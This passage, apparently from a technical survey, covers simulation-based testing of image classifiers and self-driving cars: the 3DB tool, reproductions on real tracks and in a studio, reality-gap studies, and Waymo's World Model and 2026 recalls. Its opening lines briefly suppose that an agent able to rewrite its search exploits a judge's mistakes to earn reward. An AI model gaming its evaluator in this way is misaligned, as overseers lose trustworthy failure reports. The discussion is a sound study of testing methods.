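| **Share of reported failures that are false** | **34%** | **81%** |

The judge is equally accurate in both columns. For simplicity, the search in this example finds no extra errors on clear scenes, though a good search would. An agent that can rewrite the search has more ways than a fixed program to exploit the judge's mistakes, just as a learned questioner can earn rewards by asking confusing questions. More capable agents would make this problem worse unless the judge also improved.

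One way around the problem is to define the allowed scenes with a formula. People could confirm that they recognise a rendered bus and agree that it stays recognisable when the camera moves by up to 2% of its range. Every image within those limits would then keep its label, as in a norm-bounded attack, so an agent could search those images without a judge. Madan and colleagues' results suggest that the agent would find many failures that close to the starting image. But it would never reach an overturned bus unless people had also approved that pose as a starting point.

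## Physical reproductions and failures of deployed systems

A classifier that misreads a rendered bus may not misread a real bus in the same position. A few groups have tested this directly by rebuilding the scene with real objects or driving a real car through it. Driverless taxis provide rougher evidence. Their makers simulate far more driving than a research group can, and US regulators publish some of the failures that still happen.

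### How 3DB searches scenes

Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, describe a general tool for testing vision models on rendered scenes. A test works as follows:

1. The user supplies 3D models of objects that the vision model should recognise, and a set of backgrounds.
2. The user picks "controls", which are the scene parameters that may vary.
3. A search policy, also picked by the user, decides which combinations to render.
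4. The program renders each scene in Blender, runs the vision model on the picture and records the answer.
5. A dashboard shows the accuracy for each object and each setting.

Most controls change a property of the scene before rendering, such as the object's position, orientation or surface texture, the zoom, or the background. Others alter the rendered image, for example by adding blur. The tool comes with more than ten types of control, and users can write their own.

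3DB accepts any search policy, including an adaptive one. Leclerc and colleagues mostly wanted to know how a model performs on average, so they rendered random poses or worked through a grid. An image with a detailed background took about 15 seconds to render, and they needed many processors in parallel to produce about 100 a second.

### The blind spots it reported

Leclerc and colleagues tested ResNet-18, a small classifier that gets 69.8% of ImageNet photographs right, on 3D models from 16 classes. Its average accuracy was five times as high in a factory yard as on a grey pier. When they showed it a coffee mug against 408 backgrounds, it did best against skies, fields and mountains and worst indoors and in cities, where people normally keep mugs. They attributed this to clutter, because accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose.

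One failure depended on the combination of zoom and background. The classifier usually recognised an orange at double zoom, but not in front of a particular sunlit mountain landscape. In another test, the researchers covered objects in animal skins. Accuracy fell by 90% to 95% on pictures the classifier had previously got right, and its answers tended to match the skin instead of the shape.

The most detailed case began with a map of how accurate the classifier was when each part of a mug's surface was visible. It did worse when the inside was visible. The researchers guessed that mugs in the training photographs usually have coffee in them, so they wrote a control that fills the mug with a mixture of water, milk and coffee. The classifier gave the same answer for every mixture at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. Coffee made "coffee mug" more likely, water shifted the answers towards "bucket",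 and milk shifted them towards "cup" or "pill bottle". One person went from the guess to this result in less than a day.

The mug was an awkward choice, however, partly because "cup" is hardly a wrong label for it. Even in an easy pose on a white background, the classifier recognised the rendered mug only 13.4% of the time, compared with 42% for ImageNet photographs of mugs. Some of the classifier's sensitivity may therefore come from this particular 3D model.

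### Rebuilding the scenes with real objects

To find out whether such failures happen outside the simulator, Leclerc and colleagues furnished a studio, made a detailed 3D model of it, and collected real objects for which they had matching 3D models. For each object, they chose ten rendered scenes, five that the classifier got right and five it got wrong. They placed the real object in the same position and photographed it with a phone, using an app that laid the rendered scene over the camera's view to help them match it.

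The classifier was either right on both the render and the photograph or wrong on both 85% of the time. Half of the chosen scenes were simulated failures, so a simulator with no predictive value would have matched the photographs 50% of the time. The 85% is the average of the share of simulated failures that recurred in the photographs and the share of simulated successes that did. Neither share can exceed 100%, so each must be at least 70%.

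Agreement was lower for metal objects such as the hammer and the drill. The researchers had adjusted the textures by hand and copied the studio's lighting, so a tester who does this less carefully should expect lower agreement.

The experiment varied only the object's pose and position in one room, so it doesn't confirm the findings about coffee, animal skins or outdoor backgrounds. It also can't confirm the failure rate of a whole blind spot, because it compared single scenes.

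### From a simulator to a test track

A driving system is harder to check than a classifier, because small differences in timing add up as the car moves. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used Scenic and VerifAI to choose simulated tests, then repeated them at a track in California. The car was a Lincoln running Apollo, an open-source driving system. It had to turn right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated partway and walked on. The tests varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they paused. The car failed a test if its centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's.

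About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests broke the rule. The team chose seven of the tests to repeat on the track, where a motor pulled a dummy across the road. Some had failed in simulation, some had passed with settings close to those of failures, and some had passed with settings close only to those of other passes.

| Result in simulation | Tests | Runs on the track | Runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
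| Failure | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Pass, close to failures | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Pass, far from failures | 2 | 5 | 0 |

On the track, 62.5% of the eight runs of simulated failures also failed, and 93.3% of the 15 runs of simulated passes were safe. In one run the car hit the dummy. Even if the eight runs of failures were independent, a 95% confidence interval for their failure rate would stretch from about 25% to 91%, and they were repeats of only two tests. Each of the two failures recurred at least twice, however, so neither was purely a product of the simulator.

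Results on the track also varied a lot between runs of the same test. The car had passed one test in simulation with a closest approach of 5.85 metres. On the track, it came within 1.94 metres on the first run and stayed more than 5.7 metres away on the other two. Part of this variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

Fremont and colleagues fed the timings recorded on the track into the simulator to separate such errors from the simulator's own. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope badly. Five simulations with identical settings also differed from one another, but less than they differed from the track results.

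The team attributed four of the six unsafe runs to planning, one to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would go, and one, the collision, to perception, because Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The experiment is evidence that planning failures can carry over from a simulator to the road. It provides almost no evidence about blind spots in camera images, because Apollo detected obstacles with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

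### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Knowing which part of a simulator causes the gap would help a tester decide which results to trust. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, investigated this with a small model car that drove around indoor tracks and avoided obstacles. They ran matching tests in four ways:

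- entirely in simulation;
- with the real car moving around the room but receiving simulated camera and distance readings;
- with the real car receiving real readings into which the program had inserted simulated obstacles;
- entirely in the real world.

The second setup replaces the first's simulated motion with real motion, and the third also replaces most of the simulated imagery. The sensor readings contributed more than the motion to differences in how the car behaved, and the third setup reproduced real failures better than the other artificial ones. This is a problem for searches for visual blind spots, which depend most on the images. These results come from a model car in a room, though, and the relative importance of sensor readings and motion may differ for a taxi on a freeway.

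Two other studies counted how many simulated failures recurred on physical hardware. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) searched in simulation for disturbances that made a rover's navigation fail, then tested a selection of them on the physical rover. It reported a precision of 0.9508 with three false alarms, which implies 58 real failures out of 61. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) did the same for small drones. Four of six simulated faults recurred in field tests. The two that did not involved the drone's virtual boundary and its emergency behaviour.

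| System | What the researchers repeated | Simulated failures that recurred |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier in a studio | Single scenes | Between 70% and 100% |
| Car on a test track | Eight runs of two tests | 5 of 8 |
| Rover | Disturbances | 58 of 61 |
| Small drones | Faults | 4 of 6 |

A simulated failure is therefore usually worth investigating. The car and drone samples are too small to rank the simulators, and none of these experiments tested a current vision-language model.

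*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies and found that 76% proposed ways to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor realism, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Showing only that simulated images look more like photographs does not establish that a car would pass and fail the same tests in simulation and in reality.

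### The Waymo World Model

Deployed cars face conditions that no test track contains. In February, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, Waymo, announced its World Model (Waymo, 2026), which generates the camera images and lidar readings that a Waymo car would receive in an imagined scene. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Engineers can change what the car does, rearrange the road and the other road users, or describe the weather, time of day or entire scene in words. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam recording into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have picked up.

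Waymo says the simulated scenes are meant to prepare its cars for situations too rare or dangerous to collect on the road. Its example videos include a tornado, an elephant, a car-sized tumbleweed and a suburban street under standing flood water. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* pointed out that Waymo gave no benchmark results or independent evaluations. The videos don't show how often a car that fails in a generated scene would fail in a real one.

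Waymo makes a more general case for simulation in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Nobody can safely stage a car cutting across three freeway lanes in traffic. Replaying a recording doesn't help much, because the recorded cars don't react when the tested car brakes or swerves, whereas cars in a closed-loop simulation do. A separate program, the Waymo Critic, checks millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated miles for bad driving. It acts as the test oracle, so the value of the simulated miles depends on whether it detects the car's mistakes.

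### The recalls of 2026

In the same year, Waymo issued several recalls. For driverless cars, a recall usually means a software update or a limit on where they may drive.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads, May | 3,791 | Slowed for flood water but didn't stop | Limits on driving where fast roads may flood, with a final remedy to follow |
| Construction zones, June | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones at speed | Software update, completed on 29 June |
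| Closed freeway lanes, November | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes and kept going | Still in development on 20 November |
| Manual traffic control, November | 4,488 | Didn't stay stopped for police hand signals | Software update, completed on 6 November |

The vehicle numbers include every car with the affected software, not just those that failed. The flood recall followed a single event on 20 April, which TTNews places in San Antonio, Texas. An empty car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed.

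In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo listed 13 cases of its cars entering construction zones. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking a ramp as closed. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off a closed lane. Waymo said the May cases happened because the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The update changed both behaviours and also made the cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

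In early November, three driverless Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. The state's motor-vehicle department noted that the new incidents came after the company had taken corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo paused freeway service elsewhere and filed the last two recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls covered all of the company's driverless vehicles.

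Waymo updated its cars in 2025 because some had driven past stopped school buses. NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 after finding that most of the reported incidents came after the update, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The later incidents show that the update was incomplete, but it may still have helped, since the fleet has grown and the later period is longer.

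### What the recalls reveal about simulation

Waymo's cars drove into roadworks after billions of simulated miles, even though roadworks are common and crews plan them in advance and mark them with signs and cones. Whatever tests convinced Waymo in June that freeway driving was safe again missed the conditions that led cars to enter roadworks in November. Extensive simulation, even by a company with unusual resources, therefore doesn't guarantee that a car can handle everyday conditions.

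The causes of these failures are much harder to determine. In the flood case, the car detected the water, but it may have misjudged the depth (a perception error) or judged the depth correctly and responded badly (a planning error). For the construction zones, Waymo's "and/or" leaves both explanations open, and the update's results can't separate them because the update addressed both.

The filings also don't show which scenes Waymo had simulated. Two months before the car drove into a flood, the company had shown a generated video of a flooded cul-de-sac, but that doesn't mean anyone had tested the car on a flooded 40 mph road. If nobody had, the choice of scenes needs fixing. If someone had, the simulated car might have stopped where the real one didn't, in which case the simulator needs fixing. It might also have driven on without the Critic flagging a mistake, in which case the test oracle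 needs fixing.

The recalls also leave out faults that engineers found in simulation and fixed before release. Waymo says its cars do better than comparable human drivers and greatly reduce crashes that cause injuries. An independent analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it put more cars on the road. These figures are evidence about overall safety, but they can't show how much simulation contributed, because Waymo's sensors, maps and road experience improved at the same time. The crash rate could also fall while the cars still had a blind spot for closed lanes, just as a classifier with a good average score can still have blind spots.

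### Two ways for a simulator to be wrong

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues distinguish two errors. A *false alarm* is a simulated failure that doesn't occur in reality. *False confidence* arises when a system passes in simulation but fails in reality because the simulator is easier than the real world. Most of the physical experiments above mainly measure false alarms. The rover's 95% precision, for instance, doesn't measure how many real failures the simulator missed.

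One reason is the time that track tests take. Fremont and colleagues' simulations produced about 26 failures and 1,268 passes. If a real failure recurs in five out of eight track runs, as theirs did, the chance of four safe runs in a row is about 2%. Four runs, which take about an hour, are therefore usually enough to recognise a false alarm.

Suppose that 1% of the simulated passes (an invented figure), or about 13 tests, would fail on the track. A tester who picks passes at random would need 100 runs on average to find one failure, or about 160 if each of the 13 fails in only five runs out of eight. Eight people needed half a day for about 25 runs, so 160 runs would take them more than three days. Picking passes whose settings are close to those of failures should be quicker. The only simulated pass that failed on the track had such settings.

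Physically repeating scenes that the system passed in simulation also can't reveal failures that depend on conditions the simulator can't produce. If the simulator's roads are always dry, a team that copies its scenes onto a track will test the car only on dry roads.

A tester can avoid this problem by starting from a real failure, rebuilding it in the simulator and checking whether the system fails there too. Alcorn and colleagues did this with misclassified photographs, and their renders did not reproduce nearly half of the failures on ordinary-looking pictures. *SimVerity* (2026) measures the same kind of error for other simulated agents by counting the tests they pass in simulation but fail after deployment.

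In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), robot engineers highly valued the idea of rebuilding real failures in simulation, but 37% of them rated the effort required as high. A generator that turns recordings into simulations could reduce that effort. For example, Waymo could use its World Model to rebuild the 13 construction-zone entries and count how many times the software version in use at the time drives past the cones again. A low count would mean that simulator results had given false confidence about construction zones. Even a high count would be reassuring only about the kinds of failures that have already happened on a road.
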